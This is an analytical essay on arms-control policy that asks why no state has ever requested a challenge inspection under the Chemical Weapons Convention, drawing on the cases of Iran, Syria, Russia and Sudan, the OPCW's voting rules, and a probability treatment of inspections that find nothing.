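States have some reason to trust the inspectors with secrets. Mathews, writing in Thakur and Haru, notes that the OPCW's confidentiality office received only three reports of minor incidents in 2002, and none led to a disclosure. However, this record mostly covers information that members supply about themselves, and a hostile intelligence service would probably try harder to learn an informant's name. The observer is also an unreliable channel. The inspected state can refuse to accept one, although the final report will record the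 refusal, or confine the observer to a hotel, as Erehwon did.

If the briefing fails, the inspectors have only the vague request to work from and face what the workshop called a "needle in the haystack" problem, especially at a large site. The proceedings in Tucker list two likely causes of an inconclusive inspection. One is a dispute over access, and the other is a vague mandate, which can leave the result inconclusive even if the host cooperates fully. So an accuser that says less can protect its sources better but runs a greater risk that the inspectors will find nothing.

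### Washington's case against Iran, 2000–2003

In September and October 2000, American intelligence officials told Senate committees that Iran still had "several thousand metric tons" of chemical warfare agent, in weapons and in bulk, as Tucker reported the following year. They also said Iran was seeking help from Russia, China and other countries to become more self-sufficient in production. If they were right, Iran was hiding thousands of times the one tonne that some CWC negotiators considered a significant violation. By 2007 Iran was one of 12 members that had declared former production facilities, but it was not among the six that had declared stockpiles.

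Tucker urged Washington to request an inspection within a year, or to help a close ally do so. He wanted the intelligence agencies to build a compelling case first and to share the supporting information with the OPCW. For a while the government seemed to be moving in that direction. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be "the most appropriate mechanism" for resolving concerns. In February he told Arms Control Today, in an interview for *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, that Washington was thinking about requesting some. Another official said the government had already identified "some candidates". When asked why the United States had not yet made a request, Bolton answered that the OPCW was "a very troubled organization".

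That excuse did not last long. The United States had accused the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, of mismanaging the organisation. Members voted to remove him in April 2002 and appointed a successor in July. Nine months later, at the treaty's first review conference, an American official repeated the charge that Iran had a stockpile and added that Washington believed Iran had made some nerve agents. The United States still did not request a challenge inspection. According to Mathews, it had chosen to seek clarification through bilateral talks. Such talks can stay confidential, and they don't end with a report to every member.

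Asada thinks one reason was fear that an inspection would find nothing. Chemical weapons are much harder to verify than nuclear materials, as UN inspectors had found in Iraq, so even the CWC's procedure might miss a real violation, particularly if nobody knew which site to inspect. The public might then think Iran was innocent, and Washington would find it harder to justify unilateral action against Iran. In Asada's account, leaving Iran under suspicion was less harmful than having the public wrongly believe it was innocent.

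As evidence, he cites U.S. opposition during the treaty negotiations to letting OPCW bodies rule on guilt. According to the U.S. government analysis of the treaty, the Council's job is to address concerns about compliance, "as opposed to actually deciding" whether a state has complied. The analysis interprets a "case of non-compliance" as one where a member state has decided that another has not complied. The United States thus kept the right to judge compliance for itself, whatever the inspectors reported.

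This supports Asada's explanation, but only indirectly. The United States might have taken the same position because it feared that a political body would one day rule against it. Asada also doesn't cite any official who said the United States chose not to request an inspection of Iran because it feared a null result. And the Americans got the wording they wanted, so if they still feared a false clearance, they must have been worried about how the press and other governments would read the inspectors' report.

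Negotiators once thought the purpose of challenge inspections was to clear the accused. According to a paper from the Conference on Disarmament (1984), the Geneva forum that drew up the treaty, the inspections' primary task would be to remove the grounds for suspicion. A government that wants reassurance benefits when a thorough search finds nothing, but one that has already publicly accused its rival of cheating has much less to gain from that result.

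### How much should a null result change?

A simple calculation shows how much an inspection that finds nothing should change anyone's mind. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that another state is cheating. Inspectors have a 40 percent chance of detecting real cheating, and they never raise a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, but 40 percent is not unduly pessimistic, because the random draw of rooms in the Chamberlain laboratory had only a one-in-three chance of including an incriminating one.

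In 100 such cases, the state would be cheating in 80, and inspectors would catch it in 32 of those and miss it in 48. They would also find nothing in the 20 cases where the state is honest, so 48 of the 68 null results would come from cheating states. The probability of cheating after a null result is therefore 48/68, or about 71 percent. In odds, the government starts at 4 to 1 in favour of cheating and multiplies by 0.6, the chance that inspectors miss a real violation, to get 2.4 to 1.

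So a null result should leave the accuser only slightly less suspicious than before. How much less depends on how good the inspectors are at finding violations:

| Chance that inspectors detect real cheating | Chance of a null result | Probability of cheating after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 76% |
| 40% | 68% | 71% |
| 75% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 24% | 17% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% |

Asada worries that the public will hear that inspectors found nothing and conclude that the accused is innocent, as if the bottom row applied. This could easily happen, because "Inspectors find no chemical weapons" is a short and accurate headline, while an explanation of detection rates is longer and unlikely to be on the front page. The accused government would repeat the headline, and the accuser would have to argue that the inspection it had asked for was unreliable.

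Even people who reason correctly may lose enough confidence to change their decisions. An ally that started out undecided, at 50 percent, should drop to about 38 percent after the same null result. It might have supported sanctions before the inspection but decline to afterward. The accuser can therefore lose the votes it needs even if it remains fairly confident that it is right.

In the second column, an accuser that is 80 percent sure the other state is cheating has a 32 percent chance of being proved right and a 68 percent chance of a null result. If a null result would hurt it even half as much as a discovery would help, it should expect to lose by asking for an inspection. Being more certain doesn't help much, because even an accuser that is completely sure faces a 60 percent chance of a null result. Knowing where to send the inspectors helps more. If this raised the detection rate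 from 40 to 75 percent, the accuser that is 80 percent sure would face only a 40 percent chance of a null result. But the evidence that makes a government want to accuse another may not help inspectors find a violation. The claim that Iran had several thousand tonnes of agent, for example, was alarming but didn't indicate where inspectors should look.

All of this assumes that the accuser's 80 percent is right, and the Iraq case shows why it may not be. As *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* recounts, the head of the American-led search reported in October 2003 that he had found no weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 an official commission concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's capabilities before the invasion. The United States had accused Iran at the review conference in April 2003, before either finding. The errors about Iraq don't show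 that the accusation against Iran was also false. A null result is a false clearance only if the accusation was true, and if it wasn't, refusing to inspect keeps an innocent state under suspicion. After 2003, other governments had good reason to want more than an American assurance, so the political burden of proof probably rose.

Iraq also suggests that an inspection that finds nothing restrains a determined government less than Asada supposed. UN inspectors had been back in the country for months without finding stockpiles when the United States invaded in March 2003. Their reports made it harder for Washington to win support but didn't prevent the invasion.

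### Could an accuser make a null result less costly?

An accuser could request another inspection, since the treaty sets no quota. Three independent inspections, each with a 40 percent chance of detecting cheating, would catch a cheating state 78 percent of the time. If all three found nothing, an accuser that was initially 80 percent sure of cheating should be only 46 percent sure, and should begin to doubt its own case. A fourth request might well look like abuse. But real inspections would not be independent. If the intelligence pointed to the wrong site, another visit there would be no more likely to find anything, and limits on sampling could hide the same unlisted agent each time. The inspected state would also learn from the first visit.

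States could also expect less from each inspection. Tucker and the workshop's participants thought that a violator would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors into a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing would harm it less than being caught. They therefore advised the requesting state to say from the start that it wanted to clarify a concern, and that a failure to find proof would not show that the other state was complying. This advice is sensible, but awkward to follow after accusing a state of cheating. If no result could count in the accused state's favour, other governments may ask why it should agree to be searched.

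A better argument for going ahead is that inspectors can learn something without finding proof of a violation. They might notice purchase records that don't match a plant's output, or ventilation that makes no sense for the product the plant claims to make. Obstruction, which their report has to record, can also be informative. Suppose that a cheating state that escapes detection obstructs the inspectors 70 percent of the time, while an honest state does so 20 percent of the time. In the earlier example, a null result with obstruction would then raise the probability of cheating from 80 to 89 percent, while a null result with full cooperation would lower it to 47 percent. Governments would learn more from either result than from a bare statement that inspectors had found nothing.

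But honest states obstruct inspectors too. According to Tucker, military hosts in American practice inspections tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as they could. The treaty also gives every host the right to protect unrelated secrets. If honest states obstructed inspectors as often as cheating ones did, governments could learn nothing from obstruction, and the probability after a null result would be 71 percent again. Anomalies can therefore help an accuser persuade governments that read the report closely, but they are unlikely to settle a public argument.

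Tucker's 2007 article suggests starting with smaller questions, such as whether a particular plant should have been declared. Such requests need less evidence, and finding no violation would cause little embarrassment. But they would not settle an accusation like the one against Iran, and the workshop had warned that using the procedure for trivial violations would be counterproductive.

The burden of evidence plausibly explains why Washington didn't request an inspection of Iran, especially if it didn't know where the alleged stockpile was. The explanation is weaker when an accuser knows where to look. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked about the American-led missile strikes of 2018: if the United States knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons facilities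 to bomb them, why hadn't it asked for an inspection?

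## Does fear of retaliation or escalation hold accusers back?

A government that knew which building to search might still not request an inspection, for fear of how the accused state would respond. The accused state could request an inspection of the accuser's own bases and might use the visit to spy. It could also break off talks or trade that the accuser cares about more than the inspection. These fears probably deter different governments, though writers on challenge inspections tend to treat them together. Fear of a return inspection should weigh most on states with many secret military sites, and fear of losing talks or trade should weigh most on states that need something from the government they suspect.

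### The return inspection

When the United States accused Iran of stockpiling chemical agents at the 2003 review conference, Iran's delegation denied the charge the same day and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself, partly through the law Congress had passed to implement it. Asada, writing in Thakur and Haru, sees the exchange as a hint of how a state might respond to an actual inspection request. Any state the United States wanted inspected would probably already be hostile, and if inspectors found nothing, that state could feel entitled to request an inspection of the United States in return.

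American law lets the President turn inspectors away on national security grounds, but under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention every member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. The treaty's exception for constitutional rules on property and searches limits how much inspectors see, but doesn't excuse a state from admitting them. Domestic legislation is no excuse either. Asada cites a 1932 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice that a state cannot rely even on its constitution to avoid its treaty obligations. In his view, the United States broke no rule by passing the law, since its obligation is to admit inspectors, but it would be in breach as soon as it refused them. If the United States requested an inspection and Iran then requested one of an American base, Washington would have to either open the base or openly violate the treaty it had just asked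 inspectors to enforce.

The United States could not count on the Executive Council to block an Iranian request, because the rule that makes American requests hard to block also applies to Iranian ones.

All this makes retaliation easy, but it doesn't show that fear of retaliation stopped Washington. An American request would have given Iran a better excuse to make its own, but Iran has had the right to request an inspection of any American site for as long as both countries have been members. In 2003 it answered an accusation with one of its own and went no further.

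Cuba would be unusually well placed to bring inspectors to an American site, because the naval base at Guantánamo Bay is on Cuban land. Under a 1903 agreement, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" over the land while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control". Asada expects that Cuba would gladly help an inspection team there, but he discusses this only as a legal hypothetical and doesn't explain why Cuba has never requested an inspection. Cuba may have had no violation to allege, or it may have worried that Washington would respond by requesting an inspection in Cuba. If it was worried about that, fear of retaliation would be holding back both sides, and neither would ever make the first request.

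Britain is a harder case for the retaliation theory. Its trial inspections had suggested that even sensitive sites could cope with inspectors, and it had argued publicly for using challenge inspections regularly. If a return inspection were the main thing to fear, Britain should have been among the first to make a request, but it has made none. (It may have lacked good evidence, or have worried about retaliation against an ally rather than against itself.)

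Reciprocal inspections did not worry Washington and Moscow much under the missile treaties, which limited inspections to agreed kinds of site and a fixed number a year. But a government that requests a challenge inspection under the CWC cannot know which of its own sites the accused state will ask to inspect in return, or how many requests it will make.

The accusation, Iran's reply and the American statute are public documents, but the claim that fear of a return inspection kept Washington from acting is an inference. Asada says only that it "might" be a reason, though he adds that the Bush administration tended to see arms control treaties as tools to use against others, which would make it especially reluctant to invite inspectors to American sites. Tucker's 2007 article lists retaliation among the disincentives but points to no decision that depended on it. The statute is the closest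 thing to official evidence, and it shows that Congress worried about foreign inspectors at sensitive American sites, but not that anyone weighed that worry when deciding what to do about Iran.

### Giving offence, and the quieter channels

Tucker also argues that other governments may see a request as confrontational, so a state may prefer to raise its suspicions privately. Asada similarly suggests that the United States may have been thinking of its wider relations with the countries it suspected.

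Fear of retaliation or escalation explains the lack of requests better for some accused states than for others. The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, so there was little left to break off. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes US air strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, so Washington can't have been anxious about offending its government. China and Russia are more plausible cases. By 2007, the United States had publicly accused both of violating the treaty, and it had much other business with each. Those accusations had already given some offence, but a government can ignore an accusation in a speech or an annual report, and the accuser can let it drop. A request would have gone further by requiring the accused government to act within days and by ending in a report to every member.

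The treaty offers several milder steps than a challenge inspection. A government can question another member directly or go through the Executive Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can ask the Council to seek a further one, and the Council can have the Director-General assemble experts to study the available information. The member may then request a special session of the Council. If its doubts have lasted 60 days, or if it thinks the matter urgent, it may request a special session of the whole membership. None of these steps gives anyone a right to enter a site. Only direct questioning is private, because the Council must tell all members about any request for clarification it receives.

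States do use these channels. Mathews notes in Thakur and Haru that several had already gone through the Council to settle concerns about compliance. A current example is Sudan, whose army is accused of using chlorine in its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. On 23 November 2026, OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said some members had asked for clarification under Article IX, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. She said the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to look into the reports, and she appealed to members to share any relevant information. The Washington Post had reported that the Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets.

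If those reports are right, this is the kind of hidden stockpile that negotiators created challenge inspections to find. But Sudan had already said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW in checking the American allegations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Such an offer makes a challenge inspection look needlessly hostile, even if the host then takes weeks to agree on where inspectors may go. The Council is also an awkward place to press the matter, because Sudan is a member until May 2027 and can follow the discussion of its own case from the inside. Sudan is not among the African states chosen for the next term, according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026).

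### Must members ask questions first?

Members have disagreed for decades about whether an accuser must try these milder steps before requesting an inspection. They disagree over one sentence in Article IX, paragraph 2. It begins "Without prejudice to the right of any State Party to request a challenge inspection", then says members "should, whenever possible, first make every effort to clarify and resolve" their doubts by exchanging information and consulting one another.

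China and other developing countries read this as a sequence, in which consultation comes first and a challenge inspection is the last resort. India added in 2000 that nobody could seriously argue that entering another's house should be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity", and warned that governments might abuse the right if it became routine. The European Union and Britain stressed the opening words instead, and argued that challenge inspections deter potential violators only if one could really happen at any time. Britain went furthest and said its long-term goal was to make challenge inspections more routine. It thought they could expose, delay or disrupt an illegal programme, and make it more expensive to hide.

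The text supports the European reading. "Should" is weaker than "shall", which the same paragraph uses for the duty to answer a question within ten days, so the drafters evidently knew how to impose an obligation. "Whenever possible" weakens the sentence further. Paragraph 7, on taking an unresolved doubt to the full membership, again mentions the member's right to request a challenge inspection and leaves it intact. Asada reaches the same conclusion about the law, though he sees some legitimacy in the developing countries' position. The word "first" does appear in the treaty, and a government that skips consultation without a reason is ignoring the treaty's recommendation.

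A strict sequence would also triple the time a violator has to clean up, from five days to as many as fifteen.

But paragraph 2 concerns the order of events, while Britain and India disagreed mainly about how often inspections should happen. A government could ask questions first every time and still request two inspections a year. The phrase "last resort" goes beyond the text because it implies that inspections should be rare as well as late.

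This dispute is unusually well documented because the governments set out their own positions in an OPCW magazine in 2000. It shows how some members would react to a request, which an accuser would have to consider if it needed their support later, but it doesn't establish that any particular accuser held back for this reason.

### How disuse feeds itself

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, so the next request will be the first. If members had made three or four requests a year, as some people expected, there would have been around 100 by then, and few people outside the two countries involved would have paid much attention to another. Tucker's warning that making a request would get harder with every year that nobody made one seems right.

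One reason is what other governments infer from a request. Suppose that requests were common and that one in five concerned a real violation. Other governments would then treat a new request as a sign that there was a 20 percent chance of cheating, and the accused could accept it without much embarrassment. Now suppose that governments ask only when they are at least 90 percent sure. A request then comes close to a verdict. A government that is 40 percent sure could ask in the first situation without giving much offence. In the second, its request would make it seem far more certain than it is, so it stays silent, and by staying silent it helps to keep requests rare. (The percentages are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.)

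Either situation can last, because no single government has much reason to change it. The first state to make a request would bear most of the burden of making requests normal, and later ones would benefit. Several states asking together could at least share that burden.

Disuse has also left old arguments about the procedure unsettled. In 1992 negotiators disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be and how actively the Council should guard against abuse. Mathews, in Thakur and Haru, writes that these differences remained at the 2003 review conference but drew less attention because no inspection had taken place. The first government to request one would therefore have to argue about the procedure as well as its own evidence. Asada also warns that if members design a substitute on the assumption that nobody will use challenge inspections, the assumption may become a "self-fulfilling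 prophecy".

None of this can explain how the disuse began. American officials told the Senate about Iran's alleged stockpile in the autumn of 2000, when the treaty was three and a half years old and a first request would have seemed less extraordinary. Something else must have stopped the United States from requesting an inspection then, whether weak evidence, fear of finding nothing or fear of retaliation. But habit may now be enough to keep the right unused even if the original obstacle has gone, so a reform that would have worked in 2000 might not work today.

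### Three inspections a year, or seven

The fear that inspectors will spy is older than the CWC, and it is usually the inspected state that has it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how this fear affected the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The Americans wanted inspections because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit would also give them a chance to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

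Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and that neither came from a seismologist. A made-up example shows why science could not have settled the question. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one. Three inspections would have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. The four extra visits would be worth having, but neither government could calculate whether a 28 or 55 percent chance was enough.

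Opponents of a ban could also keep raising the standard for verification. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to Daley, the technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of the treaty chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject it.

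The 1963 dispute is weaker evidence about accusers than about hosts, because it was a negotiation over a right that did not yet exist, and Washington was eager to inspect. The numbers show what each government would accept, but not how much of Moscow's reluctance came from fear of spies. Under the CWC, a would-be accuser risks being spied on mainly if the accused state requests an inspection in return. If Iran requested one at an American base, for example, it could propose one of its own nationals as the observer, though Washington could refuse.

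The danger also depends on what is being inspected. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed in place and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain many trade secrets. A chemical plant is more like a fermenter than a silo. This may be one reason why counting each other's warheads was easier for Washington and Moscow than sending inspectors into a suspect factory has been for CWC members.

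### Russia's complaint of 2022

India's fear that governments would abuse an inspection right has not come true under the CWC, since no state has used it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, offers a better test. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can call for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may open an investigation.

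In 2022, some months after invading Ukraine, Russia called for consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention over its claim that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both governments denied. The treaty's members met in Geneva in September but could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, the first time any state had done so under Article VI. It proposed an investigation by a commission of the Council's fifteen members. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

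Russia's proposal failed because ten members abstained, but it would have gone ahead under the CWC's voting rule. Blocking a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of all Council members, which would be twelve in a body of fifteen, and only three voted against Russia. The rule protects dishonest accusers as well as honest ones from a hesitant Council, so India's worry was not merely an excuse. The harm from a dishonest accusation would probably have been smaller under the CWC, though, because it sends professional inspectors rather than a commission on which the accuser sits, and a host with nothing to hide can benefit when they find nothing.

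The episode also counts against the idea that a government can avoid hostile inspections by not requesting any. The United States had never requested a challenge inspection in Russia, and Russia brought its complaint anyway. Russia's choice of forum is harder to explain. It went to the Security Council, where its opponents could veto an investigation, and by July 2025 it had still made no request under the CWC, where they would have needed 31 votes to block an inspection.

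## Why did no state request a challenge inspection over Syria or Russia?

No state requested a challenge inspection over Syria, and neither weak evidence nor fear of giving offence explains this well. Hundreds of chemical attacks there left victims, videos and samples, and the United States was willing to fire missiles at Syrian bases in response. Perhaps Russia's protection of Syria made a request pointless. Russia itself was later accused over two poisonings and the use of tear gas in Ukraine, and no state requested an inspection of a Russian site either.

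### A member that went on using gas

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, which Russia averted by persuading Syria to join the CWC and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, and by June 2014 a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations had shipped the last of the declared stock out of the country.

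By then there were new reports of attacks, mostly with chlorine dropped from helicopters. Jonathan Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown, cites a 2019 count of at least 336 chemical attacks in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The researchers who made the count attributed about 98 percent of them to President Bashar al-Assad's government. (It covers the whole civil war, so some of the attacks came before Syria joined the treaty.)

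Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so Syria did not have to declare its supplies, and it becomes a chemical weapon only when somebody intends to use it as one. Inspectors would therefore have proved very little by finding cylinders of it in a government warehouse. Sarin, by contrast, has no use outside chemical warfare, so the sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 suggested that Syria had kept part of its old programme or rebuilt it.

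### What members used instead

In a case like Syria's, the treaty already allowed members to request a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, in which the OPCW sends a team to the scene of a reported attack. No member had ever requested either. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that governments thought the political risks were too high and worried that a botched first attempt would damage the procedures. Trapp is a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, but he presents this explanation as an impression.

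Instead, the OPCW and the UN created new bodies as they went along.

| Body | Who set it up | Its question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-Finding Mission (2014) | OPCW Director-General, with Syria's consent | Did somebody use chemical weapons? | Confirmed several attacks, but had no mandate to say who was responsible |
| Declaration Assessment Team (2014) | OPCW Director-General, with Syria's consent | Had Syria declared everything? | Could not confirm the declaration while Assad ruled |
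| Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015) | UN Security Council, unanimously | Who carried out the attacks? | Blamed Syria for four and Islamic State for two; ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team (2018) | OPCW members, by 82 votes to 24 | Who carried out the attacks? | Blamed Syrian forces in its first three reports |

Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the Fact-Finding Mission let the OPCW react quickly and with less controversy, because it did not have to wait for a member to make a request. But when the team investigated the April 2018 chlorine attack on the town of Douma, it needed almost a week after reaching Syria to get to the scene, partly because of explosives and a hostile crowd.

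Members also had a stronger inspection right in Syria than the treaty gave them. In September 2013 the Executive Council told inspectors to visit, as soon as possible, any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme. The Director-General could turn down a request as unwarranted, and consultations could make a visit unnecessary, but the Council could not vote to stop one. According to Trapp, nobody ever used this right. Bertha finds no document that explains why, but suggests that perhaps no member named a site, the Director-General refused a request, or everyone regarded consultations with Syria as still under way.

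The 2013 right is a useful comparison because it removed the Council vote but still required a government to name a site. If the vote had been the main obstacle, some government should have used this easier route. At first, governments may have held back because they had a lot to lose by accusing Syria of hiding weapons while it was handing over the ones it had declared. That reason had mostly gone by the summer of 2014, but the right stayed unused for the next ten years.

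### Russia didn't have the votes

Syria's friends on the Executive Council could not have blocked a challenge inspection. Blocking one requires votes from 31 of the 41 members, so an inspection can proceed if 11 members, including the government that requested it, don't vote against it. Greengarden lists twelve Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the air strikes of April 2018, including the United States, Britain, France, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Japan. Those twelve could have prevented a block even if all 29 other members had voted for it.

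A Council vote in July 2020 shows how far Russia was from the 31 votes needed to block an inspection. That April, the Investigation and Identification Team had concluded that Syrian forces carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. The Council then adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). If all the abstainers had voted against it, the opponents would have had 12 votes, 19 too few to block an inspection.

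Judging by the same vote, the United States would probably have had to accept an inspection if Syria had responded with a request of its own. Greengarden suggests that the Council would probably have rejected such a request as frivolous. But that would also have taken 31 votes, and only 29 members were willing to condemn Syria even after the OPCW's own team had blamed it.

### Where Russia's protection worked

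Russia could do much more to protect Syria after inspectors had reported than it could to stop an inspection. Most Council decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Blocking a condemnation therefore takes only 14 members withholding their support, while blocking an inspection takes 31 votes against it. The July 2020 decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed.

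In the Security Council, Russia could block action without allies because it had a veto. In the 2013 resolution that endorsed Syria's disarmament, the Council had threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which can include sanctions and military force, if Syria used chemical weapons again. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which it had helped to create two years earlier. By then the mechanism had begun to blame the Syrian armed forces.

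Russia and Syria also attacked the Fact-Finding Mission's findings. After it reported on Douma, they questioned its choice of witnesses and laboratories and said it had no evidence that the gas cylinders had come from an aircraft. These attacks were easier to make because the team was improvised. Trapp points out that members never negotiated its terms of reference, so they had no agreed standard of proof to hold it to, and its access depended on what Syria and later Russia would support. A challenge inspection would have followed rules that both governments accepted when they joined the treaty, so Russia would have found it harder to dispute the procedure, though it could still have disputed the result.

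Laura Holgate, who had worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama White House, warned that if OPCW inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, "that just gives Assad-allied Russia ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". She was talking about investigations of attacks, but the same worry applies to challenge inspections. An accuser has more to fear from an inspection that finds nothing when a major power is ready to publicise the result.

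Russia's protection had limits, though. The July 2020 decision gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria missed the deadline. The decision also provided for inspections at two sites linked to the 2017 attacks, but Syria had not let inspectors in by February 2021, according to Masterson's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and to stand for the Council, a modest penalty that Russia could not prevent.

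Syria's refusal to admit inspectors to those two sites is probably the best guide to how it would have treated a challenge inspection, so it might have kept those inspectors out too. That would not have been the worst outcome for an accuser, because Syria could not easily have presented an open refusal as proof of innocence, and its actual refusal was followed by a penalty.

### Two inspections of Barzah, then 76 missiles

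Western states responded to two of the worst attacks with missile strikes. In April 2017, three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base, from which it believed the attack had been launched. On 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Two were storage sites near Homs, and the third was the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. The centre belonged to the agency that the US Treasury held responsible for developing Syria's unconventional weapons.

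OPCW inspectors had already visited the Barzah centre twice. In November 2016 the Executive Council had ordered inspections there twice a year, with sampling and "unfettered access" to every building and room. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that a team would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria postponed the visit, citing security. Inspectors arrived on 25 February, 37 days after the first notice, and did not see every area. They visited again in November. In March 2018, three weeks before 76 missiles hit the centre, the Director-General reported that on both visits inspectors had found no listed chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the treaty.

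Several explanations could reconcile the inspections with the strike. American intelligence about Barzah may have been wrong or out of date. Syria may have used the 37 days to clear the site. Greengarden thinks it highly likely that the centre held an unlisted chemical such as chlorine, which a search for listed chemicals would have missed, but he has no direct evidence. Scientists who worked there told reporters that they made medicines, including antivenom. None of these explanations is confirmed, and neither the inspections nor the missiles prove what the buildings contained.

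Greengarden argues that Barzah was an excellent opportunity for a challenge inspection. A challenge inspection would have cut the notice from 37 days to about five, Syria would have had to log vehicles leaving the site, and Washington could have asked to send an observer. Governments that knew the site well enough to aim missiles at individual buildings could also have supplied coordinates for its perimeter.

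Despite these advantages, the request would have been risky. Inspectors had already found nothing at Barzah twice, and a third null result, this time at Washington's own request, would have helped Moscow. Syria could have cited security again, which would have been hard to dispute in the middle of a civil war. Greengarden also thinks the accusers could have relied on the thousands of videos that Syrians had posted online, without revealing any secret sources. But those videos showed victims and helicopters, so they were good evidence that somebody had used chemical weapons and much weaker evidence about where the weapons were stored.

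### What would an inspection have added for governments ready to bomb?

Governments that had bombed Syria can't have been worried about offending it, but it doesn't follow that an inspection would have served their purpose.

The Pentagon called the 2018 strikes a response to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons, and the American, British and French leaders said they had sent a clear message. They wanted to punish Syria and deter another attack, which they could do with missiles in one night without anyone's consent. Requesting a challenge inspection would have given Syria up to five days to empty the buildings, making them less valuable targets for a government that still meant to bomb them. The three governments also did not wait for the Fact-Finding Mission to collect evidence. It had set out on 12 April, but they struck before it reached Douma.

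Still, the strikes did little to establish what Syria had left. Aircraft were taking off from Shayrat again within hours of the 2017 attack. After the 2018 strikes, American officials said Syria had stored a large quantity of chemicals elsewhere, some of it reportedly in schools and apartment buildings. An inspection could have helped establish what remained, at least at one site, and helped persuade governments that distrusted American intelligence. The strikes did not persuade those governments, and critics including Senator Tim Kaine called them illegal.

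So even a government that was sure of its case would have gained something from an inspection, mostly by persuading others. The United States, Britain and France seem to have thought they could do without this when they bombed Syria in April 2018. But a government that punishes an attack can still request an inspection later. Their thinking that April also doesn't explain why they made no request in the years before and after, when they were not bombing Syria and were dissatisfied with its declaration.

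Masterson suggests that because there had never been a challenge inspection, Assad's government may have thought it could keep and use chemical weapons at little risk. This could be true of the hidden stocks, but it is less convincing for the attacks, which the government continued after American missiles hit one of its air bases. An inspection would presumably have frightened it less than the missiles did.

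### Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine

In March 2018 Russian operatives put a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He, his daughter and a police officer survived, but in July a British citizen died after coming into contact with a discarded vial. In August 2020 a Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, who recovered in a Berlin hospital.

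Britain and Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits. A team came to each country, collected its own samples and had independent laboratories check the chemical. The requesting government receives the report and decides whether to share it, and the suspected state plays no part. Russia complained repeatedly about this. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Current Challenges Posed by Chemical Weapons*, governments also put questions to Russia under Article IX of the treaty, got no useful answer and let the matter drop.

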